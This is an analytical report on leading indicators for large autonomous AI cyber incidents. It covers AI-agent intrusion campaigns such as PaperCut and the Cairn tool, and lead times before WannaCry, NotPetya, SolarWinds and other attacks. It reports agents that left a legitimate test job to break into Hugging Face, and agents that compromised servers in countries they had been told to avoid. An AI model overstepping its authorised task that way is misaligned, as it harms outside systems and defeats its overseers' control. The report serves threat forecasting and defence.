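# Leading indicators of a large autonomous AI cyber incident

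## What a large autonomous AI cyber incident would be, and what counts as a leading indicator

A cyber incident is an event in which someone enters a computer system without permission, takes data from it or stops it from working. For decades, a person either chose each step of such an attack or wrote a program that repeated a fixed set of steps. Since 2025, attackers have also been giving goals to AI agents, which are AI models set up to plan and carry out many steps on a computer. A large autonomous AI cyber incident is one in which such agents choose most of the steps themselves and break into or disrupt real systems on a wide scale. A leading indicator is a quantity that someone can measure repeatedly and that tends to change before an event happens. To be useful for warning of the next such incident, both definitions need to be more precise than this, so that people who make different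 forecasts can later agree on who was right.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Most break-ins go through the same few stages. The attacker first gets into one machine, usually through a flaw in its software (a vulnerability), a stolen password or a deceived employee. That first account often has few privileges, so the attacker looks for greater ones, ideally an administrator's, and uses them to reach other machines on the same network. The attacker usually carries out the purpose of the break-in only after that, such as copying data, locking files for ransom or shutting something down. Some attackers stop partway and sell their access.

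A campaign in late summer 2026 against PaperCut, print-management software that many schools use, went through these stages. GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy sensors across the internet, reconstructed the timeline. PaperCut published a warning about flaws in the software on 27 August. On the afternoon of 31 August an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, opened an empty workspace and began working from that warning with AI agents. Just under four hours later the attacker could run commands on a real server in Australia, and a little over two hours after that had administrator rights over the server's whole network. The next morning hundreds of agents working together got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September the attacker had broken into 440 servers belonging to at least 395 organisations in 48 countries.

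The agents stole passwords or similar secrets from only 280 of the servers and gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, in part because the attacker had not yet followed up on the rest. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to use the access or pass it on.

Cairn, an open-source tool that several criminal groups have used for break-ins, is the clearest example of what it means for an agent to choose the steps. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes how it works, based on control panels that attackers had left open on the web. The operator enters a starting point and a goal. The agents then alternate between facts (what they have discovered) and intents (what they have decided to do next). Every fact goes onto a shared board that all the agents on the project can read, and the operator can post hints there too. Nobody specifies the steps between the start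 and the goal. A conventional attack program, by contrast, would try the same steps at every site and stop when it met something its author had not foreseen.

People can still disagree about how many of the steps an agent chose. The security firm Blackpoint Cyber recovered the PaperCut attacker's working files, and its report *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes a mix of AI, scripts and human involvement. Ordinary scripts handled the predictable parts, such as retrying failed targets up to 100 times. Notes in an AI assistant's voice record a user breaking off a long scan, and GreyNoise's timeline includes a moment when the software stopped and asked the attacker for permission to continue. But AI supported nearly everything around the break-ins, including studying the flaw, building the tools and working through failures. If the scripts count as the agents' tools, the agents did most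 of the work. If each of the several hundred break-ins counts as a separate step, that claim is weaker, because a script executed many of them. The first reading seems more natural, since we usually attribute what a tool does to whoever uses it, but a stricter reader could defend the second.

### The working definition, and what happens when its thresholds move

As a working definition, a large autonomous AI cyber incident is one in which AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps against real systems without authorisation. The agents must also compromise at least 100 organisations, cause at least $1 billion in losses, or stop an essential service for at least a day. "Without authorisation" excludes security teams that companies hire to attack their own systems, some of which Snorre also found running Cairn. "Compromise" means any unauthorised access, however shallow, to at least one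 of an organisation's systems.

These numbers are a matter of judgment. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no authoritative set of thresholds for cyber risk from AI, and the thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves differ. OpenAI's "High" level depends on whether a model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the complete takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Magic, a smaller developer, includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding flaws that nobody has yet repaired. All of these thresholds concern what a model could do, but a forecaster needs an event that either happened or did not.

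Recent cases show that moving the first threshold changes the forecasting problem a good deal. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 extortion campaign in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations, though with heavy human direction. In November 2026, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* analysed a Cairn campaign. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that its operators gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. A different Cairn user targeted well-known manufacturers and retailers. In a Reuters investigation, *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, Satter (2026) put the victims at more than 100 companies and wrote that the hacker "did almost none of the work". Forlini (2026), drawing on the same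 Reuters story in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, wrote "about 100", out of more than 1,200 websites tried, for some $5,000 in AI fees. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* describes a July 2026 break-in by agents at a single organisation, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

| Campaign | Organisations compromised | Bar at 10 | Bar at 100 | Bar at 1,000 |
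|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 (Axios) | 1 | no | no | no |
| Cairn, chip and defence targets (Zorz) | 10 | yes | no | no |
| Extortion, 2025 (Jackson and colleagues) | 17 | yes on size, doubtful on autonomy | no | no |
| Cairn, manufacturers and retailers (Satter, Forlini) | "more than 100" or "about 100" | yes | disputable | no |
| PaperCut, August–September 2026 (GreyNoise) | at least 395 | yes | yes | no |

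If the threshold is 10, such incidents are already a recurring kind of crime, and the forecaster is estimating how often they happen. At 100, one case clearly qualifies, and whether a second does depends on the preposition a reporter used. At 1,000, none of these cases qualifies, so the forecaster has to estimate the probability of something with no precedent among them.

The unit of counting matters as much as the number. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) covers a Google finding about a criminal group's agents. The "thousands" are passwords and keys, and one careless company can lose that many. The count also depends on how deep an intrusion must go to qualify as a compromise. The PaperCut figure would drop from 395 to 12 if "compromise" meant full control of a network.

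On the most natural reading, the definition has been met, though on breadth alone, probably on 1 September 2026, when the PaperCut agents' tally passed 223 servers. GreyNoise's account of the campaign includes no day-long outage of an essential service and no estimate of losses, although the victims included healthcare providers and public bodies. Losses and outages depend on what an attacker wants and how well the victim copes, so cheap agents and unpatched software do not automatically produce them. A forecaster at the end of 2026 therefore has two rather different events to predict, the next broad campaign and the first severe one.

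Small changes in a forecast's wording can decide whether an incident refutes it. *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, by AI Risk Explorer, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected fully automated "advanced" attacks to be unlikely by 2027. Someone defending that forecast could argue that the PaperCut incident was not "advanced", because the agents used flaws that the vendor had already announced and Blackpoint Cyber describes the techniques as familiar.

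### Three routes to such an incident

An agent given a legitimate job, such as a test of its hacking skill inside a closed environment, can go on to attack systems that were never part of the job. The Hugging Face intrusion, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents, happened this way. Most early signs of such an incident would be inside the company that runs the agents, in test records and in earlier, smaller oversteps. Outsiders may be able to see some of them too. In *The Great Escape*, Fetterman (2026) judged that the 2026 swarm activity linked to OpenAI was fully traceable through public records, at least in hindsight.

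Criminals or a state can also direct agents on purpose. The PaperCut campaign and the Cairn campaigns are examples, as is the 2025 espionage campaign run with Anthropic's model Claude, in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Attackers buy tools, rent servers, practise and talk beforehand, and some of that is visible. GreyNoise had been tracking the PaperCut attacker's internet address since early July, roughly eight weeks before the campaign, because somebody was using it to attack other companies' products.

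These two routes overlap a little. The PaperCut attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, yet 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in countries on that list, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise treats this as agents departing from their instructions. But Blackpoint Cyber's files show that the attacker revised the list during the campaign and at one point issued a new instruction to exclude South Africa and Brazil. Some of those servers may have been compromised while the rule was looser.

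Finally, agents could spread themselves. An ordinary computer worm is a fixed program that copies itself from machine to machine. A self-spreading agent would also work out a new way into each machine, and it would need a model to run on, either on its victims' hardware or through stolen access to a commercial model. Parts of this exist already. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of breaking into cloud systems and running an open-weight model there, meaning one that anyone can download, where the companies that monitor commercial models could not see it. In that case, people rather than an agent put the model in place. The signs to watch for would be unexplained computing bills and attacks from the machines of earlier victims. These would appear only after the spreading had begun, so they would probably give much less warning than a criminal's preparations do.

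A monitoring body that watches only one of these places will miss the other two routes, however good its instruments are.

### The vocabulary of indicators

A leading indicator changes before the event it predicts. A falling barometer is a leading indicator of rain, and the time between its fall and the first drops is the lead time. Umbrellas opening in the street are a coincident indicator, because they appear as the rain starts. Puddles are a lagging indicator. They are good evidence that it rained, but they form too late to help someone decide whether to hang out the washing.

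Suppose the same person keeps a diary for 100 days, and it rains on 20 of them. The base rate of rain is 20% a day. The barometer fell on 16 of the 20 rainy mornings, a hit rate of 80%, and on 24 of the 80 dry ones, a false alarm rate of 30%. Judging the barometer takes both rates, since one stuck on "falling" would have a perfect hit rate. Even this fairly good barometer was wrong more often than right when it fell, 24 times against 16. If rain were rarer and the two rates stayed the same, an even larger share of its alarms would be false.

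News coverage of AI-run attacks is mostly a lagging indicator. Reuters published its story on the Cairn campaign against manufacturers and retailers on 19 October 2026, 24 days after the campaign began on 25 September. A burst of agents probing hundreds of sites at once is a coincident indicator, meaning it appears while an incident is under way. Possible leading indicators include models' scores on simulated attacks, the prices that criminals pay for working exploits, and misbehaviour in laboratory tests. A single observation of this kind, such as one agent leaving its test environment, is a warning sign. It becomes an indicator only when somebody measures the same thing regularly, including in weeks when nothing happens.

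Exposure is the number of machines running software with a known, unrepaired flaw. It doesn't indicate whether an attack is coming, but it greatly affects how much damage one would do. PaperCut's announcement of 27 August was a sign of exposure, and the attacker's list of 1,005 possible target addresses, compiled within two hours of starting, was effectively a measurement of it. The eight weeks of hostile activity from the attacker's address were a sign of attack, though they didn't indicate that print servers would be next. Because exposure is always high somewhere, using it to predict timing gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate that are both near 100%. It should be used instead to estimate how far an attack would reach and to decide which machines to repair first.

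### A question that can be settled

A forecast can be scored only if its wording specifies the dates, the threshold and the source used to resolve it. The following wording would work for the breadth threshold.

> During 2027 (UTC), will AI agents break into systems belonging to at least 100 separate organisations in a single campaign, meaning activity traced to one operator, group or company? The answer is yes if, by 31 March 2028, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the UK National Cyber Security Centre, Google Threat Intelligence Group, GreyNoise or Unit 42 publishes a report that (a) counts at least 100 organisations where the agents gained unauthorised access during 2027, and (b) attributes the break-ins themselves to AI agents, not just the writing of tools or messages. A count of "about 100" does not qualify. If these bodies publish conflicting counts, the lowest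 decides. In all other cases the answer is no.

Condition (b) is deliberately looser than "most of the steps". Investigators seldom publish the share of steps that an AI chose, so a question that required that figure may never be settled. The three extra months allow for slow reporting. If the question covered 2026 instead, the same wording would resolve to yes because of GreyNoise's PaperCut report. The $1 billion and essential-service thresholds need separate questions, because a single probability for all three would make it unclear which event it described.

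A public incident database may be no more neutral a source than a list of agencies and firms. *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), a July entry in the database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, does not distinguish breaches of companies' own agents from attacks carried out by agents. Its text is AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

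Here is a bad version of the question:

> Will there be a major AI-powered cyberattack in the near future?

It has no date, no threshold and no referee, and "AI-powered" would cover a fraudulent email that a chatbot polished. Most people would spot the trouble. The next one is more dangerous because it looks precise:

> Will AI agents hack 100 companies by the end of 2027?

The question has no start date, so the events of 2026 may already have answered it. "Companies" excludes schools and colleges, which accounted for 204 of the 440 PaperCut servers. "Hack" could mean getting into a system or taking it over. The wording also doesn't specify whether one attacker must hack all 100 companies or whether the total can include victims of different attackers. This matters because *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three separate groups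 were using the same tool.

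## What was visible before past large cyber incidents

The PaperCut campaign is so far the only incident that clearly meets the working definition, and one case isn't enough to tell what signs usually precede such an incident. There is a longer record of older attacks, which people planned and ran. Eight of them, from 2016 to 2024, left enough evidence to work out which signs existed, when they appeared and who could have seen them. Each lead time here ends on the day the damage began, though that day is hard to determine in some of the eight cases.

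### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry program began locking files on Windows computers and demanding money to unlock them. It copied itself between machines without anyone directing it, and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's National Audit Office, which monitors public spending, found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments.

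WannaCry spread through a flaw in SMB, the part of Windows that computers use to share files. Its makers used an existing exploit for the flaw, EternalBlue, which most researchers believe the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained the exploit and published it.

The Shadow Brokers first released NSA tools on 13 August 2016, according to the timeline in emptywheel's *Minority Report* (2017). That was 272 days before WannaCry. Tripwire, a security company, says the release contained tools for attacking networking hardware, including Cisco's, and announced an auction for the remaining tools. Nothing in the release pointed to Windows. But some of the tools worked, so from then on an informed observer knew that the group had real attack tools.

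In January 2017 the group made a more specific offer, an SMB zero-day for 250 bitcoins, or about $220,000 at the exchange rate in SecurityWeek's *US-CERT Issues Warning After Hackers Offer SMB Zero-Day*. US-CERT, the US government's cyber warning team, responded on 16 January with *SMB Security Best Practices* (2017), which advised organisations to consider disabling the oldest version of SMB and blocking all SMB traffic at the network boundary. This was 116 days before WannaCry, and before either the patch or the leak. The advice was good. The National Audit Office later found that properly managed firewalls would have protected NHS organisations even without the patch. At the time, though, US-CERT described the flaw only as "potential" and warned that disabling SMB might cause problems. SecurityWeek thought it unclear whether the unsold tools were worth the asking price. An IT manager who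 followed the advice would have had to risk some disruption to guard against a flaw that might not exist.

Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017, 59 days before WannaCry. *MS17-010* (2017) describes the most severe of the repaired flaws as one that could let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely. US-CERT's alert, *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), followed two days later and encouraged everyone to install the update. Russo, writing for Indiana University, infers that the Shadow Brokers' January sale offer prompted the NSA, which owned the exploit, to tell Microsoft about the flaw. The group had so far shown only screenshots of file names, and Microsoft cancelled its usual monthly release in February. Emptywheel leaves the date of the NSA's warning open, so Russo's inference remains a guess. If it is right, the most effective response to any of these signs came from the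 NSA, the one organisation that knew exactly what the group had.

On 14 April, 28 days before WannaCry, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for free. Tutorials on using it began circulating on underground forums the same day, according to CyberScoop's *That was fast*.

Attackers often used EternalBlue to install a second leaked tool, DoublePulsar, a backdoor that let them send other programs to the machine later. Researchers could detect DoublePulsar remotely, so several scanned the internet to count infected machines. SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump* collected the results. The security firm Below0Day counted 30,626 infected machines on 18 April and 56,586 on 21 April. Another firm, BinaryEdge, counted 106,410 on 21 April and 183,107 on 24 April. Check Point (2017), a third firm, put the number before WannaCry at more than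 400,000.

The two counts for 21 April differ by almost a factor of two, and Microsoft publicly doubted the reports. The rise is harder to dispute, because each firm repeated its own measurement and found an increase of more than 70% in three days. Meanwhile, by Below0Day's count, the number of machines open to the attack fell only from 5.5 million to just under 5.2 million. Of all the signs before WannaCry, these repeated scans come closest to a leading indicator, and they gave 18 to 24 days' notice. They showed that attackers were getting into machines in bulk, but not what the attackers would do with that access.

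At least one group was already exploiting the flaw. Its malware, Adylkuzz, mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers, in a campaign that began by 2 May and possibly as early as 24 April. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* reports that the company's researchers discovered it only on the weekend after WannaCry. They had connected a vulnerable machine to the internet expecting to catch WannaCry, but Adylkuzz infected it within 20 minutes, and the same happened each time they repeated the test. Anyone who had run this test in early May would probably have seen automated mass exploitation of the flaw more than a week before the outbreak. Victims were less likely to notice, because Adylkuzz showed no ransom note and mostly slowed their machines. It also blocked SMB traffic to keep rival programs out, which may have limited WannaCry's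 spread.

WannaCry was also in use by mid-April. Symantec traced an almost identical earlier version to 10 February, when it infected more than 100 computers at one organisation within two minutes. From 27 March it infected at least five other organisations. This version spread with stolen passwords, so an attacker had to break into each network first. The ransomware and a way to spread it from network to network therefore both existed four weeks before someone combined them. Symantec published its analysis after the outbreak. Before that, infections at about half a dozen organisations gave people little reason to single out an obscure program.

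NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, sent trusts alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, 56 and 14 days before the attack. But the National Audit Office found that neither the Department of Health nor its agencies had a formal way to check whether trusts had complied. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts, none of which passed, and it had no power to make them improve. Its own review concluded that the organisations following its advice were mostly those whose security was already fairly mature. On the day of the attack, NHS Digital and NHS England began checking compliance by asking every provider to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch.

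### NotPetya

NotPetya struck Ukraine on 27 June 2017, 46 days after WannaCry. Ukrainian police counted more than 2,000 affected companies in the country, a figure repeated in Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, and the damage spread to multinational firms. The program demanded a ransom, but its makers had done what they could to prevent recovery of the data, according to *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) by the security company ESET. Because NotPetya used EternalBlue to spread inside networks, the public signs that preceded WannaCry applied to it too, with longer lead times of 105 days from the patch and 74 days from the leak.

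Patching alone would not have stopped NotPetya, because it also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used ordinary administration tools to reach others, including patched ones. Its first victims were infected through a supplier they trusted. Attackers had hidden a backdoor in regular updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine use. ESET examined the 2017 updates and found the backdoor in at least three, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The first came 74 days before NotPetya. Customers had little chance of noticing, since the backdoor sent stolen data to M.E.Doc's own server inside routine checks for updates.

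One visible event did point to this route. On 18 May, 40 days before NotPetya, ransomware called XData appeared, mostly in Ukraine, and ESET's data showed that it started on machines right after M.E.Doc ran. In a first account of the attacks, ESET (2017) wrote that XData had either failed or been a test for something bigger. At the time, it had assumed that the attackers were tricking M.E.Doc users with messages, because XData had not spread far. ESET released a tool for recovering the files, and the press mostly ignored the episode.

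The number of victims is a poor guide to how serious a rehearsal is. XData's small reach, for example, may have been an accident. M.E.Doc happened to release a clean update on 17 May, and ESET hypothesizes that this removed the backdoor from most customers' machines a day before the attackers tried to use it, which fits the dates. If so, the attackers could reach M.E.Doc's customers as well in May as in June, and XData looked unimportant because of the timing of an unrelated software update.

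M.E.Doc's makers may have had other warnings. A Ukrainian police official told the Associated Press that anti-virus companies had spoken to them "many times" about their weak security. But the official was preparing a criminal case, and the company at first denied any part in the attack.

| Sign | Date | Days to WannaCry | Days to NotPetya | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release of NSA tools | 13 August 2016 | 272 | 318 | anyone |
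| Official advice to switch off old SMB | 16 January 2017 | 116 | 162 | anyone |
| First known WannaCry infection | 10 February | 91 | – | the victim |
| Windows patch | 14 March | 59 | 105 | anyone |
| EternalBlue leaked | 14 April | 28 | 74 | anyone |
| First M.E.Doc update with a backdoor | 14 April | – | 74 | in practice, the attackers |
| First scan counting infected machines | 18 April | 24 | 70 | anyone |
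| Adylkuzz mining campaign | 24 April to 2 May | 18 to 10 | 64 to 56 | anyone running a honeypot |
| WannaCry | 12 May | 0 | 46 | everyone |
| XData | 18 May | – | 40 | victims and security firms |

### Mirai

In a denial-of-service attack, many machines send traffic to one target until it can no longer respond to its real users. Mirai, malware that appeared in August 2016, took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers for such attacks, largely by trying the passwords their manufacturers had set. On 21 October 2016, Mirai-infected devices attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites by name, and many well-known sites became unreachable for hours.

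The attackers had already shown what they could do. Bitdefender, a security company, dates two earlier attacks to 20 September, 31 days before the one on 21 October. One sent more than 600 gigabits per second at the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, and kept it down for three days. The other used 145,607 hijacked devices to hit the French hosting company OVH at almost 1,000 gigabits per second. OVH reported a higher figure, and Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* calls the attack the largest on public record. For a defender, both attacks were rehearsals in the sense that they used the same method earlier on other targets, whether or not the attackers meant them as practice.

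Someone then published Mirai's source code on 30 September, 21 days before the attack on Dyn, according to the *Internet of Things DDoS White Paper* from Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share threat information. Other people could then build their own versions, so a defender who had been following the original operators had to consider many more operators. Tripwire compares this release with the Shadow Brokers' leak because massively disruptive attacks followed each within months.

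US-CERT published its official warning, *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets* (2016), on 14 October, a week before the attack on Dyn. That was short notice even for people with a reason to act, and the owners of the infected cameras had little reason to, because their devices kept working and the harm fell on someone else. Krebs did find better protection for his website after the September attack. For a company in Dyn's position, the most useful information from the earlier attacks was their size, because a defence planned for the previous year's largest attack would no longer be enough.

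### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations used to monitor their networks. In the spring of 2020 attackers slipped a backdoor into Orion's updates, as others had done with M.E.Doc three years earlier. About 18,000 customers received the backdoor, and the attackers chose far fewer to spy on, including several US government departments. The public learned of the operation on 13 December 2020, after the security company FireEye had found the intruders in its own network. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

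Outsiders could see almost nothing before the SolarWinds incident. The attackers entered the company's network in September 2019 and tested harmless code in an update to its Orion software that autumn, but nobody noticed. In 2020, a few organizations privately saw signs of the intrusion. In late May, the US Justice Department spotted a server with a trial copy of Orion contacting an unfamiliar machine on the internet. It called in investigators and asked SolarWinds, which found no flaw. In July, the security company Volexity traced a break-in at a think tank to an Orion server but couldn't establish how the attackers had got into it. That autumn, Palo Alto Networks, another security company, blocked an attack on one of its own Orion servers and also contacted SolarWinds.

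All three sightings came after the first poisoned updates in March, so they gave no advance warning of the break-in. Acting on them could still have shortened the spying, by more than six months in the case of the Justice Department's sighting. Each organisation saw one server behaving oddly and had no way of knowing about the other sightings. SolarWinds heard from at least two of the organisations and was well placed to connect their reports, but it also had the most to lose from what they implied.

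### Colonial Pipeline, Change Healthcare, Volt Typhoon and MOVEit

The lead times for four later cases come from *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026). They searched public sources for signs that shared something identifiable with a later attack, such as a group's name, a piece of malware or a security flaw. They included an attack in their set of 54 only if at least one such sign was dated on or before the day of the attack, so the set leaves out attacks that had no such sign by then.

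On 7 May 2021, ransomware from a gang called DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the US east coast for several days. DarkSide's developers rented their software to partners, called affiliates, who carried out the break-ins and shared the proceeds. Security companies had published one report 270 days before the attack, on the gang's emergence, and another 16 days before, on its methods and recruitment of affiliates. A reader of both would have known that a capable gang was growing, but would have had little reason to expect an attack on a pipeline next. The attackers came in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, which Colonial, unlike the security companies, could have checked for. A US government advisory followed four days after the attack.

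US agencies issued a joint advisory on the gang ALPHV, also called BlackCat, 64 days before the attack of 21 February 2024 on Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Emeksiz and colleagues describe it as an advisory on the gang's targeting of healthcare. But the agencies only added that healthcare had become the gang's most frequent victim when they updated the advisory on 27 February, six days after the attack. The December version was a more general warning about an active gang.

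The same case shows that a sign can appear just before an attack and be unrelated to it. Two other signs in the study are database entries, dated two days before the attack, for a flaw in ScreenConnect, a remote-access program. Early reports described that flaw as the suspected way in. Andrew Witty, then head of the parent company UnitedHealth, later told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details to enter on 12 February, which was before the flaw became public.

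Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, hid in the networks of US infrastructure operators and avoided detection by using the administration tools already there. Microsoft and several governments published warnings about it on 24 May 2023, 259 days before a second government advisory on 7 February 2024. Emeksiz and colleagues use the second advisory as the end point because the campaign has no single date of attack, so their figure measures the time between two publications. The agencies said in February that the group had been in some networks for at least five years, which means the first warning came years after those break-ins. If the feared event was a later act of sabotage, the lead time had not yet ended when the second advisory appeared.

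Public warnings about the flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring large files, came only after attacks had begun. The gang Cl0p started exploiting the previously unknown flaw on 27 May 2023 and stole data from thousands of organisations. MOVEit's maker published an advisory four days after the attacks began, the public vulnerability database listed the flaw after six days, and the US government issued an advisory after 11. Emeksiz and colleagues could include the case only by dating the database entry to the day of the first attack.

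That zero is more accurate for warnings about the flaw than for warnings about the gang. In January 2023 Cl0p had used an unknown flaw in GoAnywhere, a competing file-transfer program, and claimed to have stolen data from about 130 organisations. It had also attacked users of a third such program two years before. The study allows a sign to be linked to an attack by a shared named group, so a report on either campaign would arguably have counted. Nobody could have patched MOVEit in advance, but its customers could have seen that a gang was repeatedly attacking file-transfer software, and could have kept fewer files on it.

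### Sorting the signs

In these cases, none of the public signs showed when the attack would happen, and the earliest signs were mostly the vaguest. Reports on the DarkSide gang appeared nine months before its attack but did not identify the target. The DoublePulsar counts appeared only about three weeks ahead, but they showed both the flaw and the machines at risk. The main exception was the January 2017 advice to switch off old versions of SMB, which was both early and specific.

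| Kind of sign | Past cases, with lead time in days | Who could see it | AI analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability released | EternalBlue leak (28 to WannaCry, 74 to NotPetya); Mirai's source code (21) | anyone | a capable open-weight model, or a free agent tool such as Cairn |
| Patch available but not applied | Windows patch (59 and 105) | anyone, though only owners know what they have patched | an announced flaw that agents can exploit within days |
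| Rehearsal | early WannaCry (91); XData (40); attack on Krebs (31) | victims, security firms, sometimes everyone | small break-ins by agents, or agents leaving a test environment |
| Named group recruiting or active | DarkSide (270 and 16); ALPHV (64); Volt Typhoon (259, between advisories) | readers of security reports | a known operator obtaining access to models |
| Nothing public | MOVEit (0); SolarWinds | at most a few victims | agents using flaws that they found themselves |

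Recruitment is the warning sign most likely to disappear. DarkSide advertised for affiliates because breaking into companies took more skilled labour than it had. The hacker who used Cairn against manufacturers and retailers left nearly all of that labour to agents, and an attacker who can do that does not need partners. Forum tutorials like those that followed the EternalBlue leak may also become rarer, because the PaperCut attacker's agents could work from the vendor's own warning.

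Slow preparation gave defenders time, even when they didn't use it. In one of the WannaCry break-ins of spring 2017, which Symantec reconstructed, the attackers installed a backdoor and, within minutes, a tool for stealing passwords. They did nothing for three days, returned to scan the network, then waited two more days before releasing the ransomware. An alert administrator would have had most of a week to find them. The PaperCut attacker went from first preparations to mass break-ins in less than a day. Those break-ins began five days after the vendor's warning, whereas WannaCry came 59 days after the patch. A spy may prefer to go slowly, as the SolarWinds attackers did, and AI agents can wait as well as people can, but a monitoring body can't count on attackers choosing to wait.

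AI agents that overstep a legitimate job, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, don't work for a criminal gang and have nothing to advertise or buy. The warning sign from past incidents that they are most likely to leave is rehearsal, in the form of smaller oversteps during earlier tests. These would appear first in one organisation's private records, as the unusual server at the Justice Department did.

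## How to test whether a warning sign predicts anything

The signs that preceded WannaCry, NotPetya and the other six incidents are weak evidence because they all come from attacks that happened. Calculating a false alarm rate also requires a record of the times a sign appeared and no attack followed, and nobody kept one. For instance, the first report on the DarkSide gang looks like a warning because one of the gang's attacks later shut down a pipeline, but security companies also write about many gangs that never do anything on that scale. Until someone counts those reports, we won't know how often such a report is a false alarm.

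Hindsight also makes signs easier to find. After an attack, investigators know which gang, malware and flaw were involved, and can search old reports for those names. Someone reading the same reports before the attack had no reason to single them out.

### Counting the cases in which nothing happened

Medical researchers have a standard remedy for this, the case-control study. They take a group of people with a disease (the cases) and a group without it (the controls), and compare how many in each group smoked, for example. Emeksiz and colleagues did the same for public warnings about attacks on critical infrastructure. Their cases are 54 attacks from 2010 to 2024. Their controls are 12 "null cases", nearly all of them serious flaws in software that hospitals, power companies or similar organisations used, where nobody publicly reported any disruption in the next 180 days. They searched the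 same public sources for signs connected with each of the 66 cases, then compared the ten classes of source that had produced at least three signs. Six of the ten show the range:

| Source | Attacks with a sign (of 54) | Null cases with a sign (of 12) | Median lead time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies' published research | 42 | 4 | 24 |
| US-CERT alerts | 15 | 0 | 32 |
| VirusTotal, an archive of malware samples | 6 | 0 | 0 |
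| US list of exploited flaws, with joint advisories | 9 | 4 | 24 |
| US National Vulnerability Database | 11 | 11 | 62 |
| US advisories on industrial equipment | 4 | 8 | 420 |

The National Vulnerability Database lists nearly every publicly known flaw. It had an entry for 11 of the 12 null cases, so a new entry is almost no help in predicting an attack. US-CERT's alerts are usually about threats already seen in action. They matched 15 attacks and no null cases, which looks like a very good record.

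Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers chose the null cases. They picked catalogued flaws, so the catalogue was bound to contain them, as Emeksiz and colleagues acknowledge. The selection may also partly explain why the alerts produced no false alarms, because a null case had to be free of reported disruption and the US government tends to issue alerts about things that are already causing disruption. A fairer control for an alert about one gang would be an alert about another gang that then did nothing.

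Twelve null cases is also a very small sample. If alerts accompanied 22% of such cases, about one in 20 samples of that size would still contain no alerts. Only three classes (company research, the vulnerability database and the industrial advisories) passed a statistical test individually. The six classes with no null matches, which include US-CERT's alerts, passed only as a group. Of the 54 attacks, 31 had a sign from at least one of the six.

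The links between signs and attacks vary in strength. Of the study's 161 signs, 129 share something specific with the case, such as the same malware. The other 32 are linked more loosely, for example by a similar technique or a period of geopolitical tension. When Emeksiz and colleagues removed these looser links, the number of matches with attacks in the six clean classes fell from 39 to 17, and government alerts lost the most matches. A reader would have struggled to make many of the looser connections in advance.

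Across the 117 signs dated on or before the day of the attack, the median lead time was 23 days. The middle half ranged from 6 to 59 days, and 20 signs appeared on the day itself. Medians for single sources can mislead. Ukraine's cyber response team has a median of about 24 days, but its four signs came 1, 3, 44 and 51 days ahead.

Company research and US-CERT alerts together covered 50 of the 54 attacks (93%). This is not a detection rate, because the study left out attacks with no public sign by the day they happened, and a few of the matching documents appeared only after the attack. The study also records publication dates, but not whether anyone read the documents or acted on them. NHS trusts had alerts about the Windows patch before WannaCry, but many still had unpatched machines on the day of the attack.

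A forecaster also cannot use the study's precision figures as probabilities. Company research scores 91%, because 42 of the 46 cases it matched were attacks. But attacks make up 82% of the whole collection, so a source that matched every case would score 82% without distinguishing attacks from other cases. In practice, quiet weeks vastly outnumber attacks. Emeksiz and colleagues did not measure how many alarms each source raises in an ordinary week, which is what someone running a watch most needs to know.

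### Traffic surges before new flaws become public

GreyNoise's decoy sensors can supply that kind of count because they record hostile traffic every day. In 2025 the company examined spikes in scanning, password guessing and exploit attempts against edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access gateways that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. It found 216 spikes from September 2024 onwards. A new CVE for the same technology followed 80% of them within six weeks and 50% within three.

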